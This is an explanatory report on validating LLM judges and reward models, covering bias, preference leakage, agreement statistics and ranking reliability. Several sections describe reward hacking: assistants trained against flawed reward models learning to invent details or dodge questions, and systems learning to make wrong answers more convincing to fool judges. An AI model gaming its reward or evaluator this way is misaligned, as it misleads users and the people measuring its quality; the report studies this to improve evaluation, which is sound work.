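Reward models are less dependable on unfamiliar material. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that they may have to extrapolate when a system adopts a style, length or format that was rare in the preference data. If a developer released a model that answered everything in two blunt sentences, AutoEval's results for ordinary releases would be weak evidence that it had rated this one correctly. Arena acknowledges that users' expectations change and that the differences between leading models are becoming subtler, so the reward model needs recent votes to stay accurate.

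A model can also be unusual because its developer tuned it to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Arena later called "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). AutoEval and the voters might agree closely about such a model, since the reward model learned what voters like, but their agreement would not show that the model was as useful as its rank suggested. Voters can miss factual errors, and Arena now has a leaderboard that combines votes with checks on more than 2 million factual claims.

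Arena updates each automatic score once enough people have voted, and it recommends using the scores to shortlist models before a full live evaluation. Without later human votes, an evaluator can't correct a reward model's scores this way, so it is worth collecting some human choices for any system whose responses look unlike the reward model's training data.

### Training a judge to be consistent

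*FairJudge* trains generative judges to give the same answer whether they score texts or compare them. Each of its roughly 16,000 training records contains a task, reference information, two answers, a rubric, written reasoning and a verdict. The training has three stages:

1. The model learns to imitate the reasoning and verdicts in the records.
2. It sees two judgements of the same answers, one sound and one swayed by an irrelevant feature such as length or order, and learns to favour the sound one. This stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.
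3. It judges the same answers by scoring and by comparing, and earns a higher reward when the two results agree.

In the second stage, the preference pairs follow the RLHF format but contain the judge's own judgements instead of answers to users.

The largest version, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with human labels on 76.8% of the PandaLM test set. The model it started from reached 69.6%, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B reached 72.8%. Leaving out any one of the three training stages lowered agreement by one to three percentage points.

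The gain in consistency was smaller. Scoring and comparing led to the same result 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6% before training, so the format still changed the result in about a third of cases. Consistency doesn't imply accuracy, and it could be lower on other material because the benchmark came from the same process as the training data.

Written reasoning also slows evaluation. On one graphics card, the 8-billion-parameter judge took almost 17 minutes to process 1,000 cases with explanations and 79 seconds with verdicts only. An evaluator could get verdicts alone for every case and ask for explanations only in disputed ones.

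A stronger "teacher" model, not people, supplied the sound judgements in the second stage. Liu, Li and colleagues warn in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that a judge trained on a teacher's verdicts can learn to favour the teacher's own responses. *FairJudge* tries to prevent this by varying the teacher that supplies the material. Training on preference pairs brings a judge closer to human preferences only if the labels reflect them, so it helps to know who supplied the labels before choosing a trained judge.

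### Using pairs to train a scoring judge

Training on pairs can also improve a judge that will only evaluate one text at a time. Suppose a judge has to decide whether answers are correct. Its training data might include a short correct answer about history and a long incorrect one about chemistry. These two examples alone don't show whether the labels depend on length, subject or correctness. Two answers that are identical except that one says the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and the other says 1991 make it clear that the labels depend on correctness.

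In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) built such pairs automatically. For each labelled answer, one language model wrote a similar answer to the same question, meant to get the opposite label. A second model compared the two answers in both orders, and the researchers kept the pair only if this model reached the expected verdict both times. They then trained Qwen3-8B on the single answers and the pairs together, separately for each of six yes-or-no criteria, including correctness and invented information.

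The table shows how well the judges scored single answers. The measure, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 100 and gives the "yes" and "no" cases equal weight.

| Training | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Two separately trained judges, merged | 86.6 |
| Single answers only | 87.9 |
| Single answers and pairs together | 90.4 |

Training on pairwise comparisons alone barely improved the judge's scoring. The pairs were useful when added to labelled single answers, though the gain was only 2.5 points. The judge trained on both kinds of data was also trained on more examples, which may account for some of that gain.

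Merging means averaging the parameters of a judge trained to score and one trained to compare. It had worked better than joint training for an earlier judge, Prometheus 2. Zangooei and colleagues argue that the best method depends on where the pairs come from. Merging moves every parameter by the same fraction, while joint training gives more weight to whichever task is more sensitive to that parameter. Suppose the best value of one parameter is 1 for scoring and 3 for comparing, and scoring errors grow nine times as fast as comparing errors when the value is wrong. An equal merge sets the parameter to 2. With equal amounts of data, joint training sets it to

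(9 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 10 = 1.2

This keeps the judge close to the best setting for scoring. When the pairs come from a separate dataset, merging has a different advantage, which is that the two judges make different random errors that partly cancel out. The argument relies on a simplified approximation of training, but the results fit it. Joint training beat merging on all six criteria.

The trained judge also scored 11.8 points higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of three large commercial and open models, but those models had no examples of where each dataset draws the line between "yes" and "no". The result is a good reason to train a small judge for a narrow, repeated task, but it doesn't show that the small judge is better in general.

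### When a system and its evaluator share errors

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A system trained against such a model will tend to apologise more. If an evaluator trains a judge on the same preference pairs, the judge may learn the same error and score the extra apologies as an improvement.

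The general problem is called reward overoptimisation: the score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured it with assistants and reward models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Two larger reward models stood in for human judgement, and had also labelled the pairs that trained the small ones. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale and calculated how much of the apparent improvement the larger models did not confirm:

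unconfirmed share = 1 − (gain according to the larger models / gain according to the training reward model)

If the training reward model's score rises by 2.0 and the larger models' score rises by 1.2, the unconfirmed share of the gain is 40%. After reinforcement learning, this share was between 41% and 66%. Quality as measured by the larger models mostly levelled off instead of falling, probably because a penalty kept the assistants close to their starting point.

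The assistants trained with different reward models learned different bad behaviors. The researchers asked them factual questions and questions about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, companies and other things.

| Assistant | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reinforcement learning | 10% | 83% |
| Llama, before reinforcement learning | 21% | 95% |
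| Qwen, trained with Qwen reward model | 10% | 97% |
| Llama, trained with Qwen reward model | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen, trained with Llama reward model | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, trained with Llama reward model | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident, specific details, whether or not they were true. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and assistants trained with it often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. An evaluator who used either reward model to measure progress would have counted the behaviour it wrongly rewarded as a success.

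Choosing among finished outputs has a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 64 responses, 42% of the gain was unconfirmed with models trained on 5,000 pairs, and 17% with models trained on 80,000. An evaluator who uses a judge to pick the best of many prompts or model versions, then reports the same judge's score for the winner, will therefore overstate the winner's quality, though by less if the judge was trained on more data.

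A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set does not show how well it holds up when systems are trained against it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) discusses judges that did better on validation tests when they reasoned before answering. This advantage shrank, and often reversed, once developers trained systems against the judges.

A second evaluator can expose some of the errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that reward models that perform similarly on their training data can give very different scores to a system that has moved away from that data. A sudden disagreement between two reward models is therefore a useful warning, though agreement is less informative. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites evidence that a system trained against one judge can learn to make wrong answers more convincing, and that these answers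 can also fool judges from other model families.

### Judges that favour models trained on their answers

A judge and a system can share preferences even if no reward model connects them. Developers often train a new "student" model on answers written by a stronger one. If the stronger model or a closely related model later judges the student, it may favour the style the student learned. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call this preference leakage. It differs from self-preference because the judge is assessing another model's answers.

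Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model, called a student, on each set of answers. They compared the students in pairs, using the three large models as judges. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o is the judge, but only 40% of the time when Gemini is. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than that. Li and colleagues calculated this excess for both judges and averaged the two.

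With GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, the average excess was 23.6% for students based on Mistral 7B. If the two judges were equally biased and the students equally good, each judge would give its own student a win rate of about 62%. The size of the effect depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the answers | Preference leakage |
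|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself been trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same developer and model series | 8.9% |
| Same developer, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage was close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama were the judges (−0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students). The two judges could still have been unfair, because the measure detects only differences between judges and would miss a preference that both judges share but people don't.

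Leakage was 5.2% when the large models only chose between pairs of responses and the students learned from those choices through DPO. Copying a judge's answers seems to transfer much more of its style than learning from its preferences does. Leakage also rose steadily with the share of training answers that came from the judge, with no safe threshold.

The judges could not identify their own students' answers much better than chance. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers carried recognisable traces. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut leakage between GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge from 17.5% to 9.0%. This suggests the judges were responding to a familiar style without recognising its source.

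Prompting is therefore unlikely to help much. On pairs with human labels, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly favoured its students more often than it wrongly rejected them, by 17.8 percentage points with the ordinary prompt and 18.3 with a prompt meant to reduce the bias. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate calibration set lowered the difference to 7.3 points.

### Keeping training and evaluation apart

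A system's final score should not come from anything used to train it or to choose between its versions. This excludes the reward model, the preference pairs that model was trained on, and any model whose answers the system learned to imitate.

It is better to test an evaluator on preferences from labellers who did not contribute to its training data, as the InstructGPT team did with its reward models. Held-out pairs from the same labellers keep the evaluator from scoring well by memorising examples, but they reflect the same habits as the training data, such as a fondness for lists.

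Large public datasets make this separation harder. Arena publishes part of its data and shares conversations with developers testing unreleased models to help them improve those models. A developer could therefore train a system on the preferences of the same voters whose data trained AutoEval. New human votes are a better check on such a system than a reward model, although voters with the same tastes may still overlook some of its flaws. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using human judgements held back from training to evaluate any system trained with a reward model.

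Evaluators often cannot find out what a commercial model was trained on. They can still record what is known about each candidate's training, avoid judges from the same model series as any known teacher, and repeat the comparison with a judge from an unrelated developer. If the two judges rank the systems in a different order, the pairs on which they disagree are the best ones to show to people.

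## Checking the judge against people and known answers

A second judge can reveal that a ranking is doubtful, but not which judge is right. To find that out, an evaluator has to check each judge's verdicts against people's choices between the same texts, and against the correct answers on items where those are known.

### A validation procedure

Suppose a company wants an LLM judge to rank six versions of its customer-service assistant. It can check the judge in four steps:

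1. Draw a random sample of the pairs that the judge will have to compare, and ask people to choose the better answer in each. Give them the same criterion and the same options as the judge, including a tie. Show some of the pairs to two or more people, to learn how often people agree with one another.
2. Ask the judge about the same pairs in both orders, and measure how often its verdicts match people's.
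3. Rank the six versions once from the human votes and once from the judge's verdicts, and compare the rankings.
4. Repeat the second step on pairs with a known right answer, such as a correct and an incorrect explanation of the refund policy.

A judge can do well on one of these checks and badly on another, so none of them can replace the rest.

If the judge agrees with people on 80% of 300 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. With 100 pairs, it is about 8. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 20 graduate-level annotators averaged 7.3 minutes per pair when the answers came from models of different ability, and 10.4 minutes when both came from the same model. At the faster rate, collecting one vote on each of 300 pairs takes about 37 hours.

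The company should settle the judge's prompt before it looks at these votes. If it tries ten prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with people, some of that agreement will be luck. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, avoided this by testing their software on 1,000 human-labelled comparisons, then settling the prompt and the analysis before requesting any verdicts on another 4,000.

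### From raw agreement to kappa

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge and people give the same verdict. It can be high simply because one system usually wins. Two raters who both tend to pick that system will often agree, even if neither can tell when it has done badly. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In this invented example, people and a judge each compare a new system with an old one on 100 prompts.

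| | Judge prefers new | Judge prefers old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer new | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| People prefer old | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The judge agrees with people on 80 of the 100 pairs. But both prefer the new system 85% of the time, so they would agree often by chance:

chance agreement = 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

kappa = (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.22

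A program that always picked the new system would have reached 85% agreement with people, with a kappa of zero. The second row of the table shows the judge's weakness. It found only 5 of the 15 prompts on which people preferred the old system, and the team most needs to see those cases before it switches.

If people and the judge had each preferred the new system half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

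Kappa also depends on how the evaluator labels the verdicts. The example labels them "new" and "old". If the evaluator shuffles the order of the answers and records "first" or "second", each rater picks "first" about half the time, and the same verdicts give a kappa of about 0.60. Kappa with position labels shows whether the judge can find the better text in a pair, while kappa with system labels shows whether the judge adds anything to the knowledge that one system usually wins. A report should state which labels it used.

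Kappa is useless when the correct label is the same for every pair. RewardBench's standard format always puts the better response first, so every judge gets a kappa of zero, as Norman and colleagues point out. When they shuffled the positions, their judges scored between 0.62 and 0.90.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. The judges compared answers from MT-Bench, RewardBench and JudgeBench. In MT-Bench, experts had voted for the better answer. JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness in subjects such as mathematics and coding.

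On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with the experts was between 79% and 85%, but kappa was only between 0.38 and 0.51. On a 100-point scale, each judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than its raw agreement.

Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which explains only part of it. With three equally common verdicts (A, B and tie), chance agreement is one third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. A kappa of 0.48, which is typical of the better judges, corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%. The rest arises because the raw figures exclude pairs the experts called ties, while kappa includes them. Zheng and colleagues' agreement figure for GPT-4 in 2023 also fell sharply when they included ties. The judges evidently have trouble recognising when people see no difference.

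A judge's rank also depended heavily on the benchmark. The table shows kappa, with the judge's rank among the 21 in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1st) | 0.84 (2nd) | 0.90 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2nd) | 0.88 (1st) | 0.88 (4th) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 (3rd) | 0.55 (13th) | 0.83 (12th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5th) | 0.28 (20th) | 0.77 (17th) |
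| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 (17th) | 0.72 (5th) | 0.83 (10th) |

The judges ranked fifth and 17th on MT-Bench differ by only 0.035, so the ranks exaggerate the differences between judges. On JudgeBench, the same two judges differ by 0.43. An evaluator who chose Llama 3.3 70B for its MT-Bench result would have picked one of the worst judges in the study at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Repeating a judgment is not enough to validate it, because a judge that always picked the first text would be perfectly repeatable. In the same study, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time, but also the largest position bias of the 21 judges.

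Position bias can also grow with the difficulty of the material. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict with the order of the answers on 13% of MT-Bench pairs and 38% of the harder JudgeBench pairs, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so on only 4% of MT-Bench pairs and 2% of JudgeBench pairs. The preference for longer answers was tiny for every judge, with a correlation between length and verdict below 0.011.

Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa and position bias, running the judge at least three times, and using at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness. They used a single English prompt and turned off or limited any built-in reasoning, so evaluators who use a judge differently cannot assume the same figures apply.

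### When the ranking depends on the judge

Evaluators often accept weak agreement on single verdicts because they expect the errors to average out in a ranking. Han and Kim tested this expectation on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons of answers from nine systems, each with a visitor's vote. Five judges compared each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties. Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim predicted that agreement on single verdicts, measured by kappa, would be low, but that the typical judge's ranking would have a Kendall's tau above 0.8 with the human ranking.

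| Judge | Kappa | Kendall's tau | Pairs of systems ordered differently from the human ranking (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The median kappa was 0.22 and the median tau was 0.67, so the prediction about rankings failed. Two judges came close to the human ranking, while Luna's ranking had little relation to it.

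The kappas make the judges look somewhat worse than they were, because every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. Han and Kim kept only votes that picked a winner, but the judges could still end up with a tie, and did so on 12% to 22% of pairs. If voters and judges chose the left and right answers equally often, Flash-Lite's figures imply that it matched the voter about 70% of the time when it picked a winner. Luna's imply about 54%, which is close to guessing.

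More verdicts helped only when the judge's preferences were already close to the voters'. On 23 pairs of systems, voters chose one system at least 60% of the time. For 22 of these pairs, random samples of 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite pointed to the voters' favourite at least 95% of the time. On eight of the pairs, it took samples of at least 50 human votes to be that reliable, so a well-matched judge can be less noisy than individual voters. But with samples of up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus never reached 95% on eight pairs and Luna never did on 16.

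Those judges had steady preferences that differed from the voters'. For example, voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while the Opus and Sonnet judges both ranked it fourth. Luna, an OpenAI model, scored Anthropic's systems far higher than voters did, so self-preference does not explain every case, and avoiding judges from a candidate's own developer would not have prevented that error.

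The study has some limits. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may account for its poor result. Rank correlations are also imprecise with only nine systems. The researchers dropped a sixth judge, an open-weight model, after seeing part of the results, and they describe the reason as logistical.

### What a second judge can catch

An evaluator without human votes may check a result by repeating the comparison with a judge from another developer. Han and Kim tested this check with their three low-cost judges on 23 pairs of systems for which human votes showed a statistically significant winner. They counted a judge as reaching a conclusion if its judgments also showed a significant winner, and they counted the conclusion as correct if that winner was the one the voters preferred. When they used one judge to check another, they counted only the conclusions that both reached.

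| Judges | Conclusions (of 23 pairs) | Correct conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 |

On average, 80% of a single judge's conclusions were correct, compared with 90% of the conclusions two judges shared. All of this gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite didn't improve accuracy, because each made only one error and it was the same one. Requiring a second judge to agree with Luna removed six of Luna's seven wrong conclusions, but left 15 of the 23 pairs without a conclusion.

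Agreement between two judges does not prove that either is right. Without human votes, the evaluator cannot tell whether both judges are good or only one is. Disagreement between them is still a useful warning.

Adding more judges does not solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked one judge the same question several times and took the majority verdict. With the small model Qwen3-1.7B as the judge, going from one vote to five raised accuracy on an adversarial benchmark only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent.

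In a study Arena published on September 30, 2026, Han and Kim report that the company had twelve models judge 1,460 English comparisons from its site. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

The judges were not necessarily wrong in the other 39.4% of cases. If 60% of visitors preferred answer A and 40% preferred answer B, a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would match a randomly chosen voter only 60% of the time. The disagreement could come from differences in taste among voters, a bias that all twelve judges share, or both. Collecting several votes on each pair would help separate these explanations.

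Han and Kim's data are ambiguous for the same reason. The three low-cost judges all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the comparisons where each picked a winner, but would have done so on only 3.5% if their disagreements were independent. When the results were combined for each pair of systems, which averages out the quirks of single votes, the three judges reached the same wrong conclusion about only one pair.

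### Which disagreements affect a ranking

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that evaluators worry too much about overall agreement. Most disagreements are over texts of nearly equal quality, where people also disagree and a mistake does little harm to the ranking.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the better of two texts should win 52% of the time if their strengths differ by 0.1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. Errors on close pairs tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but repeated errors on pairs far apart in strength push a text well away from its proper place.

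Brocai and Becker first tested this with simulated judges that all matched a simulated person's choices exactly 60% of the time. The judges differed only in whether their errors fell on close or distant pairs. The rankings got worse as more of the errors fell on distant pairs.

They then had six small models rank 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand, and 200 student essays by quality. They compared these rankings with human ones and measured how often each judge gave the same verdict when the two texts were swapped. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the most distant quarter of pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the ranking. For the closest quarter, the correlation was only 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few combinations.

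One judge, Gemma-3-4B, gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of the school-text pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma usually gave inconsistent verdicts on similar texts, but its verdicts on very different texts were enough to rank most of the collection.

This argument works best when the items vary widely in quality, as school essays do. On a leaderboard with several systems nearly tied at the top, the close pairs determine which system comes first, and Brocai and Becker acknowledge that these pairs will matter more as judges improve. The argument also does not apply to Luna, since half of its conclusions were wrong on pairs of systems with a clear human favourite.

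An evaluator can sort the pairs by how far apart the two texts are in the human ranking, then report the judge's agreement with people separately for the closest quarter of pairs and the most distant quarter. If the judge often disagrees with people about distant pairs, it is probably applying a different standard, and the evaluator should read those texts before using the judge's ranking.

### How consistent people are

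Human votes are noisy too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* had annotators compare pairs of answers to 50 questions in both orders. The verdicts for the two orders conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from six models of varying ability, and on 33.2% when one model had written all six answers. The most consistent LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave conflicting verdicts on 7.2% and 25.0% of pairs in the full question set.

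The researchers conclude that human annotation may not be a reliable gold standard. However, they gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so the human figures measure disagreement between people, while Gemini's figures measure how often one model's choice changed with the order. One model's choices unsurprisingly match more often than those of two different people.

Human disagreement affects how high a kappa the evaluator should expect. Yang and colleagues compared judges' agreement with people to people's agreement with one another on two datasets. On PandaLM's pairwise comparisons, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.75 with the human annotators, who reached 0.92 with one another, so the judge had plenty of room to improve. On a set of technical answers labelled on a three-level scale, the best judge reached 0.62, while people reached only 0.56 with one another. The judge's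 kappa was lower on this second dataset, but the human labels were too inconsistent to show better performance.

If people often disagree, the evaluator can collect several votes on each pair and compare the judge with the majority. If the votes still split evenly, the criterion may be too vague or different readers may want different things, neither of which is a flaw in the judge.

### How many human labels a judge can save

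Evaluators often label a small sample by hand and use it to correct a much larger number of judge verdicts. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge grades each answer with 90% accuracy, whether the answer is right or wrong. The judge rejects 90 of the 100 wrong answers, but also 90 of the 900 right ones. A rejected answer is therefore as likely to be right as wrong, and the evaluator needs a person to check which it is.

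If judge verdicts cost nothing and the evaluator uses them in the best possible way, a standard formula gives the number of labels still needed:

labels with the judge = labels without the judge × (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true marks. In the example r² is 0.39, so 610 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 1,000 human labels alone. If the system and the judge were both 99% accurate, r² would be 0.49 and the evaluator would need 510 labels. As both accuracies rise together towards 100%, the number of labels needed approaches 500 but never falls below it.

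Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings in their experiments than this limit allows. The limit matters most for the newest models, because the evaluator may have no judge more accurate than those models. A judge clearly stronger than the systems under test can save more.

Even a highly accurate judge needs to be checked against labels. Suppose two systems are two percentage points apart and a judge grades 95% of answers correctly. If most of the judge's errors favour the weaker system, it can still rank them in the wrong order.

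### Preferred answers and correct answers

Many evaluators use pairwise comparison for tasks with no answer key, so they cannot check whether the preferred system is also more often right. In *Correct Looks Better* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Remeli and Hardt tested this on five benchmarks with known answers, on subjects from school mathematics to graduate-level science. Five LLM judges compared answers from between 10 and 27 models without seeing the answer key. Remeli and Hardt then compared the resulting Bradley–Terry rankings with the models' actual accuracy.

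The two rankings matched closely on all five benchmarks, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79. On four of them, 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order.

Pairwise comparison was especially useful when the judge was weak. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, judges also marked each answer as correct or incorrect on its own. The two methods did about equally well with a strong judge. With a weak one, marking single answers produced a ranking about 38% of the way from the correct order to its reverse, while comparing answers produced one 20% of the way.

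Recognising correct answers explains only part of this success. In about 60% of pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, and Remeli and Hardt found that judges relied on superficial cues in these cases. Repetitive text, for instance, could lower the chance that a judge preferred one answer from 0.81 to 0.29. Yet rankings based only on these pairs still had a tau of 0.68 with the accuracy ranking, compared with 0.80 for all pairs. More accurate models apparently also write in ways that judges prefer.

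That link is useful for ordinary models, but a developer could break it by training a model to write better without making it more accurate. The evaluator therefore cannot assume the same result holds for a system tuned to win comparisons.

Preference and correctness can also conflict on longer work. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), users submitted their own data and chose between two complete analyses written by AI agents. Three LLM judges then compared 500 of the same pairs. The judges agreed with the users on 66% to 67% of the pairs, and their rankings of the 12 models correlated with the users' ranking at a Spearman's rho of only 0.46 to 0.64.

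In 37 of those pairs, the judges agreed that one analysis had better charts and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct analysis 40.5% of the time, while the judges chose it 68% to 78% of the time. This suggests that users paid more attention to presentation, but it does not prove that the judges were better at spotting errors, because they had decided which analysis was more correct. Independent statisticians would have to check the 37 pairs to establish that.

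Which judge looks best can depend on the standard. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with Chatbot Arena's voters more than the larger Opus 5.5 did. But on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on correctness, Haiku had a kappa of only 0.65, compared with 0.88 for Opus 4.6, an earlier large model. Haiku may therefore be better at predicting votes, while a larger model may be better at finding mistakes.

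When a correct answer exists, showing it to the judge often helps. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, even on some problems it could solve when asked separately. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution reduced them to 3. Newer models are far better at mathematics, but a judge may still follow the reasoning in front of it instead of working out the answer itself.

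### What human votes can validate

Human votes can show whether a judge predicts the choices of a particular group of people on a particular kind of text. That may be enough for a company that wants to know which chatbot its customers will prefer, if the votes come from those customers. Votes from Chatbot Arena's visitors are weaker evidence, because they ask different questions and may have different tastes.

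Votes cannot establish that an answer is true or safe, or that it will work. Brocai and Becker, for example, had teachers choose the school text they thought students would understand more easily. A judge that matches the teachers perfectly predicts only their opinion, and finding out which text students understand better requires testing the students. Having doctors check medical advice and running code also give better evidence than a reader's preference.

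A successful check of one judge does not automatically carry over to a new one. Yang and colleagues tested four successive versions of the MiniMax M2 model on three sets of human-labelled pairs, and none of the three upgrades brought a statistically significant improvement on any set. The human-labelled pairs are therefore worth keeping private and using to test the judge again whenever its model or prompt changes.

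The software that reads the verdicts needs checking as well. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, two judges debated each pair before deciding, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. But the program recorded "A" whenever it could not find a verdict in a judge's first response. It also did not save the responses, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from the debate rather than from these default verdicts.
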